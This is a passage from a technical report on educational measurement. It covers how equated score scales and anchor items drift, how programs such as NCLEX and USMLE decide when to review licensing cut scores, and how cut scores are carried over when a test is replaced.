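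Shorter chains should also help. Wiberg simulated four successive forms under 39 sets of conditions and equated the newest to the oldest by four routes. The direct link always had the smallest error, and the route through both intermediate forms always had the largest. In *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, Gafni and Melamed (1990) studied chains of forms with real data from Israel's university admissions test. Single links generally had less error than chains, but longer chains were not consistently worse than shorter ones. Gafni and Melamed suggest that a long chain through similar groups of candidates may do better than a short one through dissimilar groups. This fits a standard recommendation, which Wiberg cites, to link forms given at the same time of year whenever possible.

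### When the anchor items themselves drift

A change in the difficulty of the anchor items changes the cut score. In the earlier worked example, the new group's lead of 0.6 points on a 20-question anchor moved the new cut from 68 to 66. Suppose instead that the groups were equally able, the anchor was a separate unscored section, and one of its questions had leaked. If the share of candidates answering that question correctly rose from 30% to 90%, the anchor average would rise by 0.6 points, which is the new group's entire lead. The program would set the cut at 66 instead of the correct 68, and would pass 73% of the new candidates instead of 66%.

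Anchor items that become harder have the opposite effect. If a question describes a treatment that doctors no longer use, recent graduates may miss it however able they are. The new group then looks weaker than it is, and the program sets the cut too high.

The usual check is to put both sets of difficulty estimates on one scale and compare each anchor item's difficulty on the two occasions. This can reveal an item that has moved relative to the others, but not a change that affects them all equally. If every anchor item became 0.2 logits easier, the data would look the same as if every candidate had become 0.2 logits more able. Some newer methods do not require analysts to choose trusted anchors beforehand. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a survey of methods for finding items that work differently in different groups, points out that these methods still need an assumption to establish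 a common scale. A program therefore has to assume something stayed the same, such as the average difficulty of the anchor items.

The effect on the scale depends on how many anchor items drift and whether they drift the same way. Battauz (2022), in *Testing for differences in chain equating*, simulated a chain of forms that each shared five questions with each neighbor. Making two questions harder by 0.4 in each of two forms shifted the conversion between the ends of the chain by about 0.3, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is about 1. Simple averaging gives nearly the same answer, since moving two of five questions by 0.4 shifts the anchor average by 0.16 per link, or 0.32 over two links.

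Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026), in *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, found a milder effect when one or two of eight anchor items drifted. Drift of up to 0.5 made the equating more variable but did not cause meaningful bias. When weaker candidates also skipped more questions, the error was larger than the sum of the two effects. Whether a shift is meaningful depends on the decision, however. On a Rasch scale that averages the anchor difficulties, a drift of 0.5 logits in two of eight questions would shift the scale by 0.125 logits, which is more than the 0.07 by which NCSBN deliberately raised the nursing cut score in 2004.

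### How programs decide which anchor items to drop

Many programs use a numerical threshold. The American Board of Family Medicine and the American Board of Pediatrics flag an anchor item if its difficulty has changed by at least 0.6 logits. For a question that 70% of candidates used to answer correctly, that means a rise to about 81% or a fall to about 56%. The boards then "unanchor" the question, meaning they re-estimate its difficulty from current data and stop using it to link the forms.

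O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues report that this rule usually flags 10% to 25% of anchor items in family medicine. In pediatrics it flags 5% to 15% on the largest examinations and 10% to 30% on subspecialty examinations, which have far fewer candidates. Part of the difference is probably noise. If 100 candidates answer a question on each occasion and about 70% get it right, a change in its difficulty must be about 0.6 logits to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 400 candidates, a change of 0.3 is enough. A fixed threshold of 0.6 therefore discards some sound questions on small examinations and keeps some drifted questions on large ones.

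When a question has very few answers, only very large drift is detectable. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) analyzed a dataset from an online tutoring system in which the typical question had about five answers in each period. The share of correct answers would have had to jump from 50% to 92% between periods for a statistical test to detect the change.

Other programs use a significance test instead of a fixed threshold. *Assessing professional competence in optometry* describes a licensing exam on which 20 of the 120 scored questions also appeared on the previous exam. The analysts remove any shared question that falls outside a 95% confidence band, fix the rest at their earlier difficulties, and set the cut so that passing requires the same ability as before. Even if nothing had drifted, about one shared question in 20 would fall outside the band by chance.

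Analysts can also reduce a drifting question's influence without removing it. Suppose seven of ten anchor questions keep their difficulty and three become 0.8 logits easier. The average change is 0.24 logits, but the median change is zero. Robust linking methods work somewhat like the median, giving less weight to questions whose difficulty changes differently from most. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses such a method to link successive periods of testing. That method needs the anchor set to be stable as a whole, whereas reusing each question's old difficulty estimate requires every reused question to be stable.

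Whether to ignore the three easier questions depends on why they became easier. If candidates had passed them around, keeping them would make the new group look 0.24 logits more able than it is and lower the cut. If schools had started to teach the topic well, the new group would know more, and ignoring the questions would erase part of that gain. The answers could look the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the questions and find out what schools have taught and what candidates have shared online.

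Dropping questions also changes what the anchor measures. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Quality Control* (2011) advise programs to document why they dropped any shared question, how this affected the equated cut score, and what content the remaining questions cover. *Differential Item Functioning* warns that if analysts select the anchor set using the same data from which they estimate the questions' difficulty, the usual confidence intervals and significance tests are not valid at their stated levels. A program that reports the equating error as if it had chosen the final anchor set in advance may therefore overstate its precision.

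Programs that test often can check each question continuously. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) describes a procedure that, after every administration, checks each question for a sudden change in behavior. It is designed to limit the proportion of changed questions among those it has not flagged. The procedure suits leaked questions better than outdated ones, because a leak usually changes a question's difficulty abruptly.

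### Equating back to an early form by a second route

Analysts can estimate how much error has built up over a long chain by converting scores to an early form through a second route, such as a direct link or a different chain, and comparing the results. Checks on individual questions cannot show the accumulated error. If the pass rate in the first table fell to 77% because the candidates were weaker, both routes would give roughly the same cut. If the cut had drifted up by 2.5 points, a sound second route would give a lower cut.

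Two routes always differ a little because of sampling error. Battauz's test checks whether they differ by more than sampling error alone would produce, so a significant result points to a systematic problem. Its power depends on the number of candidates. It cannot detect a bias that affects both routes equally, and it doesn't show which route is wrong.

*Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores* (Puhan, 2007) compared equating routes on three tests with cut scores, using pairs of parallel chains and a single long chain. The routes gave somewhat different conversions, but the effect on who passed was not large. A test with one cut score can tolerate considerable drift elsewhere on the scale, as long as the conversion is accurate near the cut. Puhan cautions that the result might not hold if a program introduced a new cut score. Battauz reports that Puhan's 2009 article on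 parallel chains ignored differences too small to matter once a program rounds its reported scores.

When a form is equated back to itself through a chain of other forms, every score should return unchanged, so the right answer is known. Gafni and Melamed did this with a form from April 1985 and found that the Tucker method, the poststratification method in the earlier worked example, nearly always had the least error. When they ended the chains with a different group, which had taken the same form in June, a method attributed to Levine did better than Tucker's in 13 of 25 comparisons.

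One likely explanation is that the Tucker method's bias grows with the difference in ability between the groups on either side of a link. In a circle that begins and ends with the same people, those differences add up to zero, and so do the biases, which can make a biased method look accurate.

The longest series of drift studies concerns the SAT, whose sections are scored from 200 to 800. In *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, Modu and Stern (1975) linked 1963 and 1966 forms directly to a 1973 form, bypassing the equatings in between. The 1973 candidates' official scores averaged 14 points higher in verbal and 17 points higher in mathematics than the direct links would have given them. Modu and Stern could not explain the discrepancy.

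A direct link over ten years assumes that the old questions are still as hard as they were for a person of a given ability. If dated vocabulary had made the 1963 questions harder by 1973, that year's candidates would have looked weaker than they were, which would produce the same discrepancy as an upward drift of the scale.

In *A Scale Drift Study*, Liu, Curley and Low (2009) had candidates in 2005 take SAT forms from 1994 and 2001, then equated the two forms directly. Comparing the result with the original conversion showed that the verbal scale had drifted up and the mathematics scale had drifted down by a similar amount. The same program ran both sections, so its general procedures alone do not explain the drift. Liu and colleagues recommend building such checks into the schedule of forms. The *Statistical Standards* of NCES, the US federal agency for education statistics, also call for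 monitoring the stability of any scale that stays in use.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, repeated the exercise by giving a 2005 form alongside a 2010 form. Reading and mathematics had drifted up by no more than 5 points on average, which accumulated random error could explain. Writing had drifted up by 11 points, which probably had some other cause. If the standard deviation is about 110 points, the writing drift is a tenth of a standard deviation. An upward drift of that size on a licensing test with an 84% pass rate would raise the pass rate to about 86%.

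### Control charts and stable groups

Giving an old form again is expensive and exposes its questions, so programs also look for unusual changes in their existing results. Haberman, Guo and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions*, examined SAT administrations from April 1995 to December 2003. The conversions from raw to reported scores were very stable, except at the extremes. Average scores varied with the season and rose slightly over the period, more in mathematics than in verbal.

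The drift that Liu and colleagues measured between 1994 and 2001 affects how to interpret that rise. If the mathematics scale drifted down, candidates' mathematics improved more than their scores did. If the verbal scale drifted up, some or all of the verbal gain may have come from the scale. Stable conversions don't rule this out, because a small bias can accumulate even when each form differs very little from the last.

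Control charts, which come from factory quality control, give this kind of monitoring a rule for when to investigate. After each administration, the program plots a statistic, such as the average score, and investigates if it crosses a limit. The International Test Commission recommends control charts for programs with many small administrations and names two kinds, the Shewhart chart and the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

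Suppose the average score normally varies around 75 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and then a change in the scale permanently raises the average by 1 point. A Shewhart chart usually signals when a single result is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. After the change, each administration has only about a 2% chance of crossing that limit, so the chart takes about 44 administrations on average to signal.

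A CUSUM chart adds up the deviations. A typical version subtracts an allowance of half a point from each deviation and signals when the total passes 5. The total grows by about half a point per administration, so the chart signals after about ten. It is therefore better at finding small, lasting changes, while a Shewhart chart is enough for a sudden large one, such as one caused by a mistake in a conversion table.

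Both charts give false alarms unless they account for the time of year. The SAT's averages varied by season, so a program with a similar pattern should compare each March with earlier Marches. Neither chart can show what caused a change, because a more able group raises the average just as an upward drift of the scale does.

A program can reduce that ambiguity by restricting the comparison to a group whose make-up is fairly stable, such as first-time candidates who trained in the same country. Suppose that 90% of first-time candidates pass and 40% of repeat candidates do. If the share of repeaters rises from 10% to 24%, the overall pass rate falls from 85% to 78%, even though neither the standard nor the two groups have changed.

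A change in the share of repeaters can also distort the equating itself. Royal and Raddatz (2013), in *A Cautionary Tale about Item Equating with Fluctuating Samples*, describe a scenario in which an analyst checks visible characteristics such as sex and ethnicity but not whether candidates have failed before. The new group contains more repeaters, and many anchor items appear to have changed in difficulty, so the analyst unanchors them and the scale jumps. The mistake is discovered because nearly everyone who took both tests scored lower the second time, despite further training. The drop is especially suspicious, since people who have failed once tend to do a little better on a second attempt, if only because some of them were unlucky the first time.

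Royal and Raddatz say that the risk of such errors leads many analysts to equate using only first-time candidates. Richard Smith, the editor of the *Journal of Applied Measurement*, disputed their diagnosis in a published reply. Since the Rasch model allows for a weaker group, a larger share of repeaters should not make particular anchor items look unstable. If it does, some items work differently for repeaters, which is a form of item bias. In that case, leaving repeaters out of the equating gives a steadier scale, but the program still applies that scale to repeaters, for whom some items have a different difficulty.

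Smith's argument is a good reason to compare the anchor difficulties of first-time and repeat candidates before excluding either group. The first-time group also changes over time, because schooling changes and so do the economic conditions that lead people to apply. A fall in its pass rate is better evidence of a problem than a fall in the overall rate, but the program still needs stable anchor items or a second equating route to tell whether the candidates or the scale has changed.

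## When a new standard-setting study is due

Monitoring can show that a reported score still represents the same ability. It cannot show that this ability is still enough for the job, because that depends on what the work now demands. Programs check on their cut scores at different levels of effort:

- In routine monitoring, analysts examine pass rates, question statistics and equating results, usually at least once a year. They take the cut score as given.
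- In a review of the standard, also called revalidation, the body responsible for the credential asks whether the argument for the cut score still holds. It may keep the cut, move it or replace it.
- In a new standard-setting study, a fresh panel rates questions and recommends a cut score.

A review of a cut score doesn't have to include a new standard-setting study, although the large American programs hold one for every review. A small certification board could survey its profession, find that the work has not changed, and keep its cut score without convening a panel. A board can also keep its old cut score even if a panel recommends a higher one.

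### What professional rules require

The main American reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and NCME publish together. Under the 2014 edition, a program should document how it arrived at a cut score and periodically check that a scale in long use is stable. A provision on licensing and certification tests adds that the passing level should depend on the knowledge and skills the occupation requires, and that programs should not adjust it to control how many people pass.

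Few of these rules specify a number of years. The Buros Center for Testing's *Standards for Accreditation of Testing Programs* (2017), a condensed version of the 2014 edition for programs seeking accreditation, calls for a statistical review at least annually. The review covers the score distribution, score reliability, the consistency of pass-fail decisions, and separate pass rates for first-time and repeat candidates. Programs should also reevaluate practice in their field "periodically" and keep gathering evidence, favorable or not, on whether the scores support their intended use, but Buros sets no interval for either duty.

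The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA), which accredits certification programs, requires a documented standard-setting study that relates examination performance to proficiency. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, requires those bodies to reconfirm the fairness, validity and reliability of each examination at intervals they define and can justify. Neither specifies how many years a cut score can stand before a new study, so a program has to choose its interval and justify it.

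The American testing standards are about to change. According to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), the three sponsors appointed a committee in June 2024 to revise the 2014 edition. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a joint session on the revised foundations for April 10, 2026. AERA describes another session, on the chapters about test development, administration and scoring, where the committee presented major proposed changes and asked members for their reactions. NCME's *Testing Standards* gives the 2014 edition as the current one. A new edition has practical consequences for programs. Cizek's *Checklist for Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, which offers criteria to people who run licensing and certification tests, was revised after the 2014 edition replaced the 1999 one.

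### How often real programs review

Under a motion that NCSBN's member boards adopted in 1989, its board of directors must evaluate the NCLEX passing standards every three years (NCSBN, 2022). NCSBN runs this review alongside its three-year review of the test plan, so that the panel can rate questions written to the plan about to take effect. In the latest round, one panel was scheduled to meet in July 2025 for the registered-nurse examination and another in September for the practical-nurse examination, which licenses nurses with a narrower scope of practice. The board was to decide in December (NCSBN, 2025). The cut for registered nurses stayed at 0.00 logits when the new test plan took effect on April 1, 2026 (NCSBN, 2026).

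NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026) gives the history of the registered-nurse cut score. The last column shows the chance that a candidate exactly at the cut correctly answers a question of difficulty zero.

| In effect from | Cut score (logits) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 1998 | -0.42 | 40% |
| April 1998 | -0.35 | 41% |
| April 2004 | -0.28 | 43% |
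| April 2007 | -0.21 | 45% |
| April 2010 | -0.16 | 46% |
| April 2013 | 0.00 | 50% |

The board kept the existing cut score in 2001, 2016, 2019, 2023 and 2026, half of its ten decisions since 1998.

Besides the panel's recommendation and past pass rates, the board sees an annual survey of nurse educators and employers. This evidence is thin. For the 2004 decision, O'Neill and colleagues report 4,800 questionnaires over three years, of which 356 were usable. Converting the answers to a cut score also tends to raise the cut. If educators consider 92% of their graduates competent, analysts find the cut that 92% would pass. But employers mostly meet nurses who have already passed, so any answer below 100% implies a higher cut. In the paper's invented data, employers rated 93% of new nurses competent, which translated into a cut of -0.26 logits, higher than the -0.35 then in force. When asked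 directly, 75% of employers wanted the standard to stay where it was.

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which physicians take in several steps, reviews each step's cut score every three to four years. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) had a cut of 209 from 2014 until July 2022, when it rose to 214, as USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2022* (2022) announced. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced a further rise to 218. The committee that decides includes members of state medical boards, medical school faculty, practicing physicians, residents and members of the public. It weighs:

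- recommendations from panels of physicians and educators who have no affiliation with the program,
- surveys of residency directors, faculty, state licensing representatives and examinees,
- trends in examinees' performance,
- the precision of scores and its effect on who passes.

Precision matters because with a higher cut score, fewer unqualified candidates pass but more qualified ones fail, and the committee has to decide which error is worse. Candidates get little time to adjust. USMLE (2025) announced an upcoming review on May 7, and candidates learned the new score on June 16, two weeks before it applied.

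The Alliance for Physician Certification and Advancement (APCA), a much smaller program, certifies physicians in the use of ultrasound. It reevaluates its cut scores about every three to five years, citing changes in medical practice and periodic changes in examination content. Its council reviews the panel's results, performance trends, score precision and past cut scores, which is nearly the same list as USMLE's without the surveys. For an existing examination, the panelists are specialists who already hold the certificate, so they know the work but may have an interest in keeping the credential exclusive.

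### How compromise methods use expected failure rates

An Angoff panel judges questions and, as Castle Worldwide notes, does not aim for a particular pass rate. Its cut score can therefore conflict with the same judges' beliefs about the people taking the test. In the invented NCLEX data, the nine judges thought on average that 21.1% of first-time candidates educated in the United States were not competent, but their ratings of the questions led to a cut score that would fail 33%. Compromise methods look for a cut score that takes both kinds of judgment into account.

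Suppose candidates' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and panelists using the Hofstee method would accept, on average, cuts from 64 to 72 and failure rates from 5% to 30%. The analyst draws a straight line from a cut of 64 with 30% failing to a cut of 72 with 5% failing. The line crosses the curve of actual failure rates at a cut of about 67, which fails 21% of candidates.

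The Beuk method asks each panelist for one cut score and one expected pass rate. Suppose the averages are 73 and 80%, but only 58% of candidates score 73 or more. To find a compromise, the analyst draws a line through the panel's average point, with a slope equal to the standard deviation of the panelists' pass rates divided by the standard deviation of their cut scores. If these are 8 percentage points and 4 score points, the slope is 2, and the line meets the actual pass rates at a cut of about 69, which 72% of candidates pass. If the standard deviation of the cut scores were 2 points instead, the cut would be about 70, because the method moves less from an average when the panelists agree on it more closely.

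In the NCLEX example, the Beuk method lowered the recommended cut from 175 to 166 correct answers out of 300 and raised the projected pass rate from 67.0% to 78.2%. NBCRNA, which certifies American nurse anesthetists, has used the Angoff and Hofstee methods together to evaluate its cut scores, and its governing body may still adjust the panel's recommendation.

These methods protect a program from a cut that nobody would accept in practice, but they also make the standard depend on who takes the test. In the Hofstee example, suppose the average candidate is 2.5 points weaker in the year of the next review, and the panelists name the same limits. The cut falls from 66.9 to 65.7, and the failure rate rises from 21% to 25%. With the old cut, 29% would have failed, so the new cut hides about half of the decline. This is hard to reconcile with the rule against adjusting a passing level to control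 how many people pass. The harm is small if a program uses the method once and then carries the cut forward by equating. A program that applied the method at every review could lower its standard each time a weak group took the test. So could a program that let limits on the pass rate override the panel, as MRCP(UK) sometimes did before it switched to equating.

### How far two panels differ by chance

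A new panel almost never recommends exactly the old cut score. Before a board treats the difference as evidence that something has changed, it needs to know how much the recommendations of two equally good panels would differ if nothing had changed.

Suppose a panel's cut on a 100-question test has a standard error of 2 points. When a program compares the cuts from an old panel and a new one, both have this error, so the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if it is larger than 1.96 × 2.8, or about 5.5 points. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the error and the number of panels.

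| Standard error of one panel's cut | Gap needed, one panel each time | Gap needed, three panels each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 points | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 points | 8.3 | 4.8 |

A gap of 5.5 points is large in practice. With the same mean of 75 and standard deviation of 10, raising the cut from 65 to 70.5 would reduce the pass rate from 84% to 67%. Schools and candidates would notice that drop, yet the panels' results could differ by this much even if the standard had not changed.

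A single panel can also easily miss a real change. If experts now truly expected 3 points more than before, the comparison would reach the 95% criterion only about 18% of the time. Expectations would have to rise by about 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. Equating makes a change even harder to detect, because placing both recommendations on the same scale adds error. If 16 equatings separate the two studies and each adds a random error of 0.5 points, as in the earlier example, the gap between the recommendations has to exceed 6.8 points to meet the criterion.

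The published NCLEX figures suggest that a standard error of about 2 percentage points is realistic. The nine judges' totals ranged from 159 to 207 out of 300, which gives their average a standard error of 2.1 points, or about 0.09 logits. The averages of two such panels would have to differ by about 0.24 logits to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than the largest single change in the registered-nurse cut since 1998 (0.16). Without the two strictest judges, the required gap would be about 0.1 logits. But the judges discussed each batch of questions together, which probably made their totals more alike than if they had worked alone, so the standard error may understate how much another panel's result would differ.

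Few researchers have repeated a whole study with new judges. Tannenbaum and Kannan, in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments* (2015), compared two independent panels on each of nine teacher licensing tests and found the question ratings and recommended cuts reasonably consistent. This is encouraging, but both panels for each test worked under the same organization's procedures, so their agreement is weaker evidence about panels that meet years apart with new facilitators, new training and a new description of the barely qualified candidate. The Korean nursing professors discussed earlier set cuts that differed by 2.4 points between two forms, well within the 5.5 points that chance could explain, but the same people judged both forms. NCSBN's reviews would make an excellent long-run replication study, but it keeps its panels' results confidential.

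Some programs address the problem by holding more than one panel. After its most recent analysis of veterinary practice, ICVA, the council that runs the North American veterinary licensing examination, held three standard-setting meetings with more than 30 experts in total. It considers one meeting sufficient but wanted wider expertise and a safeguard against groupthink. If the panels' errors are independent, averaging three panels' results reduces the standard error from 2 points to about 1.2. The errors will not be fully independent if the same staff train every panel in the same way.

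Boards also protect themselves by moving the cut only part of the way to a panel's recommendation. In the invented data for 2004, the cut in force was -0.35 logits and the panel recommended -0.01. The board chose -0.28, about a fifth of the distance. This caution makes sense if the board trusts an old standard that has worked for years at least as much as it trusts one new panel. But if the panels keep being right, it can leave the standard out of date for a decade.

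Panel error does not fully explain the history of the NCLEX cut scores. Random errors would push the cut down as often as up, but all five changes to the registered-nurse cut from April 1998 onward were rises, which would happen by chance about once in 32 cases. The practical-nurse cut has risen six times since 1999 and never fallen. Nursing may have become steadily more demanding, which was NCSBN's stated reason for the rises in 2004 and 2013. Asking how high the standard must be to protect the public, as the board did in 2004, may also make it more willing to raise a cut than to lower one.

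### Which reasons justify moving a cut score

People who ask for a review usually have a reason in mind, and the reasons differ in what they cast doubt on.

| Reason | Performance standard | Cut score |
|---|---|---|
| Practice has changed | In doubt | In doubt |
| New test plan, same work | Stands | In doubt |
| The earlier study was flawed | Stands | In doubt |
| The pass rate fell | Stands | In doubt only if the scale drifted |
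| Practitioners are scarce | Stands, unless the work changed too | Stands, unless the work changed too |

A change in practice is the strongest reason for a new standard-setting study, and the evidence for it comes mainly from outside the test. In April 2026, NCSBN began a new round of what it calls continuous practice analysis, sending seven versions of a survey about the tasks of entry-level work to nurses who had passed their examination within the past 12 months. The results resembled those of earlier studies. Surveys like this can detect a change in the work that a panel's recommendation is too noisy to reveal. They show which tasks beginners perform, but a panel still has to decide how well beginners must perform them.

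A procedural flaw in the earlier study, such as judges who had never supervised beginners or a form that did not follow the test plan, justifies a new panel even if the job has not changed. An unpopular result is not a flaw, though it is easy to mistake for one afterward. In the invented data, two of the nine NCLEX judges recommended cuts that only about 20% of first-time candidates educated in the United States would pass. A board could conclude that these two misunderstood the task, or that only they took it seriously. Dropping them raises the projected pass rate by more than 11 points, so a board that decides after seeing that effect is in practice choosing a pass rate. It can avoid this by writing a rule for extreme judges beforehand.

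A falling pass rate attracts the most attention but is the weakest reason for a new standard-setting study. In 2025, the pass rate on the registered-nurse examination for first-time candidates educated in the United States fell from 91.16% to 86.70%, though the cut score had not changed. With more than 185,000 such candidates in each year, sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so chance does not explain the drop. If ability is normally distributed, a decline in average ability of about a quarter of a standard deviation would produce it. Pearson, which delivers the test, attributed the drop to the make-up of the candidate population and to changes in when people take the test, and called it consistent with expected variation.

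The rate had risen almost twice as much shortly before. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?* gives 79.9% for the same group in 2022 and 88.6% in 2023, the year NCSBN redesigned the examination. The publication's *NCLEX pass rates dip in 2025* reports that critics responded to the rise by claiming the test had become easier. These swings are larger than the effect of a typical change in the standard. After the board raised the cut in 2004, the first-time pass rate for the next quarter was 1.6 points lower than a year earlier.

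The board kept the cut at 0.00 logits in the latest review, and the pass rate alone was not a reason to change it. Weaker candidates would not have justified a lower standard, and if the scale had drifted, the board would have needed to repair the equating. A sharp rise or fall in the pass rate is a good reason to run the drift checks early.

A shortage of practitioners is the hardest case, because a high cut score does harm when patients go without care. *Licensure Examinations*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, states that the sole purpose of such an examination is to identify people with the minimum knowledge and experience to work safely and competently. On that view, the number of vacancies is irrelevant. O'Neill and colleagues describe how a shortage could even justify a higher standard. If hospitals are short of senior nurses, beginners work with less supervision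 and care for more and sicker patients, so they need more ability to practice safely.

The opposing argument concerns who benefits from a high cut. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, trace licensing partly to the medieval guilds, which controlled entry to a trade and so influenced prices and wages. Critics still say some examinations keep out qualified people, particularly from underserved communities. Margolis and colleagues cite a Utah court ruling that African hair braiding lay beyond the public-protection interests of the state's cosmetology board, so a braider could work without a license.

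These arguments bear on how a board should weigh its errors when it sets or reviews a standard. They do not support lowering the cut score during a hiring shortage and raising it when vacancies fill, because patients need the same competence from a nurse licensed during a shortage. A state that disagrees can set its own cut score for the NCLEX, but it would have to defend that score on its own, and its results would no longer transfer to other states.

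### A fixed calendar or named events

The main argument for reviewing cut scores on a fixed schedule is that practice usually changes too gradually for any single event to trigger a review. New nurses, for example, take on slightly sicker patients each year. If the ability that safe practice requires rises by half a point a year on the 100-question test, the cut score will be 6 points too low after twelve years, even though no single year stood out.

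A fixed schedule also keeps the timing out of the hands of people who want a particular result. If a board reviews its standard only after schools complain about failures, it starts with the suggestion that the standard is too high. O'Neill and colleagues point out that if the people who set the standard answer to an organization that promotes the profession, they may appear to protect the profession instead of the public, even when they don't. A fixed date cannot remove that conflict of interest, but it stops interested parties from influencing when the review happens.

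Panel error can be an argument against fixed calendars. If a program adopted each new panel's recommended cut unchanged, and each cut had a standard error of 2 points, the cut would typically move by 2 or 3 points at every review, even if the work had not changed. Near a cut of 65 in the running example, that would change the pass rate by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points every three years. Candidates of equal ability would get different results depending on which panel's cut was in force, which is the unfairness that equating is meant to prevent.

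A review doesn't have to end in a change. NCSBN has kept its registered-nurse cut in half of its reviews. New panels also have an advantage over equating, because their errors don't accumulate. If each link adds a random error of 0.5 points, an equated cut is as uncertain after 16 links as a single panel's recommendation, and any bias in the equating adds further error. A program with four new forms a year reaches 16 links in about four years. An occasional panel is therefore a useful outside check on a long chain of equatings, although one panel can reveal only a large error.

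Reviews triggered by an event start with a known reason. The board can use a new scope-of-practice law or test plan to decide what to examine and which experts to invite. Small programs benefit most, since panelists have to leave their practices for days. But somebody has to declare that the event has happened. The staff who would do so are often the ones who would have to organize the study, and credential holders may not welcome a finding that their qualification is out of date.

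A program can reduce that weakness by listing the events in advance. These might include a change in the law on what practitioners may do, a practice survey in which beginners report a stated share of new tasks, a revised test plan, and a failed drift check. The program would still miss gradual changes that stay below every threshold, so it also needs a deadline for review even if none of these events occurs.

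Established programs already combine scheduled reviews with reviews prompted by change. NCSBN reviews its standard every three years or when the test plan changes, though it extended one interval to four years to align the review with the 2023 redesign. ICVA ran its three panels after an analysis of veterinary practice. APCA's range of three to five years lets it wait for new content or act early. None of them has published evidence that three years works better than five, and panel error is large enough that there is no reason to expect a visible difference in a slowly changing profession. If the required ability moved by half a point a year, it would shift 1.5 points in three years and 2.5 in five, and a single panel could not reliably detect either change.

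The case for a short interval between studies depends on how quickly the work changes and how good the evidence about that work is. A profession that surveys its new entrants every year can go longer between panels because the surveys show how the job is changing. A small program with no such survey has less reason to trust an old cut score, and a panel every five years may be the only time anyone compares the test with the work.

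## When the test itself is replaced

Equating works because successive forms follow the same plan. Sometimes a program replaces that plan, for example to add skills the old test did not cover, swap multiple-choice questions for written tasks, or move from paper to computers. The old and new tests then measure somewhat different things, often with different reliability, so they do not meet the conditions for equating, and no adjustment can make their scores interchangeable. The program can still relate the two sets of scores, but it must decide how much of the old standard to keep.

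### Concordance and bridge studies

A concordance is a table that pairs scores on two tests that measure related but different things. It often uses the same arithmetic as equipercentile equating, and Moses lists the same data-collection designs for concordance and equating. But equated scores are interchangeable, while a concordance shows only that two scores held the same rank within one group of people.

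Suppose half of a group passes the old exam, and the concordance sets the new cut so that half passes the new one. If scores on the two exams are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8, about 20% of the group will pass one exam and fail the other. Some of that disagreement is measurement error, which would also appear between two forms of the same exam. The rest comes from people whose strengths suit one exam better than the other.

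In a bridge study, the program gives the old and new versions of a test at about the same time, either to the same people or to randomly equivalent groups, to measure the effect of the change. When the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, moved reading and mathematics from paper to tablets in 2017, it still gave some randomly chosen pupils the paper version. The results may justify continuing the old scale or publishing a concordance, or they may show that the tests differ so much that the program should start a new scale.

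### How the link depends on the group

Suppose an old law exam tests only knowledge, and its replacement weights knowledge and drafting equally. Two groups of candidates know the law equally well, but the group trained in legal clinics drafts better. Scores on both exams have a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and the old exam's cut score is 65.

| Group | Old exam mean | New exam mean | New score that matches 65 |
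|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in lectures | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Trained in clinics | 70 | 73 | 68 |

On the old exam, 69% of each group passed. If the program builds its concordance from lecture-trained candidates, the new cut is 65, and 79% of the clinic-trained candidates pass. If it uses clinic-trained candidates, the cut is 68, and 58% of the lecture-trained candidates pass. Larger samples would not remove the difference, because scores on the two exams depend on different skills and the groups differ in those skills. A program can estimate the concordance separately for its main groups to see how much the choice of group matters, and it should check the concordance again if its mix of candidates changes.

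The people supplying the data also have to try equally hard on both tests. Programs often recruit volunteers who have recently taken the real exam and ask them to take the new one, which does not count. If low effort lowers the volunteers' scores on the new exam by 3 points, a 65 on the old exam will be matched to a 62 on the new one when it should be matched to a 65. Once the results count and candidates try their best, 79% rather than 69% of a group like the lecture-trained one will pass.

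### Three ways to set the new cut

| Choice | Evidence it needs | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the old cut across by a link | People who took both tests, or equivalent groups, with similar results across the main subgroups | About as many people in the linking group pass as before |
| Have a panel confirm or adjust the linked cut | A link, plus expert judgment of performance at the cut on the new test | The old description of a barely qualified candidate still fits those who just pass |
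| Set a new standard on a new scale | A full standard-setting study on the new test | Those who pass meet the new standard, with no claim about old scores |

Carrying the old cut score over to the new test costs little and avoids a sudden change in pass rates. But it preserves any mistake in the old cut and assumes that the new content doesn't change how much ability the job requires. Setting a new standard avoids both problems but reintroduces panel error and ends comparability with earlier years.

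The middle course is common in American school testing, where states call it standards validation. Center for Assessment's *Re-Envisioning Performance Standards Validation* (2019) recommends a new scale and new standards after a significant change in content or design. For smaller changes, it notes that states often ask only whether the written descriptions of each performance level still fit the test. This check can miss changes, because moving a test online or changing its question formats may alter what it measures without making any description wrong. The Center also warns that states sometimes don't check whether the old scale still applies because they mistakenly believe the panel will make any adjustment needed.

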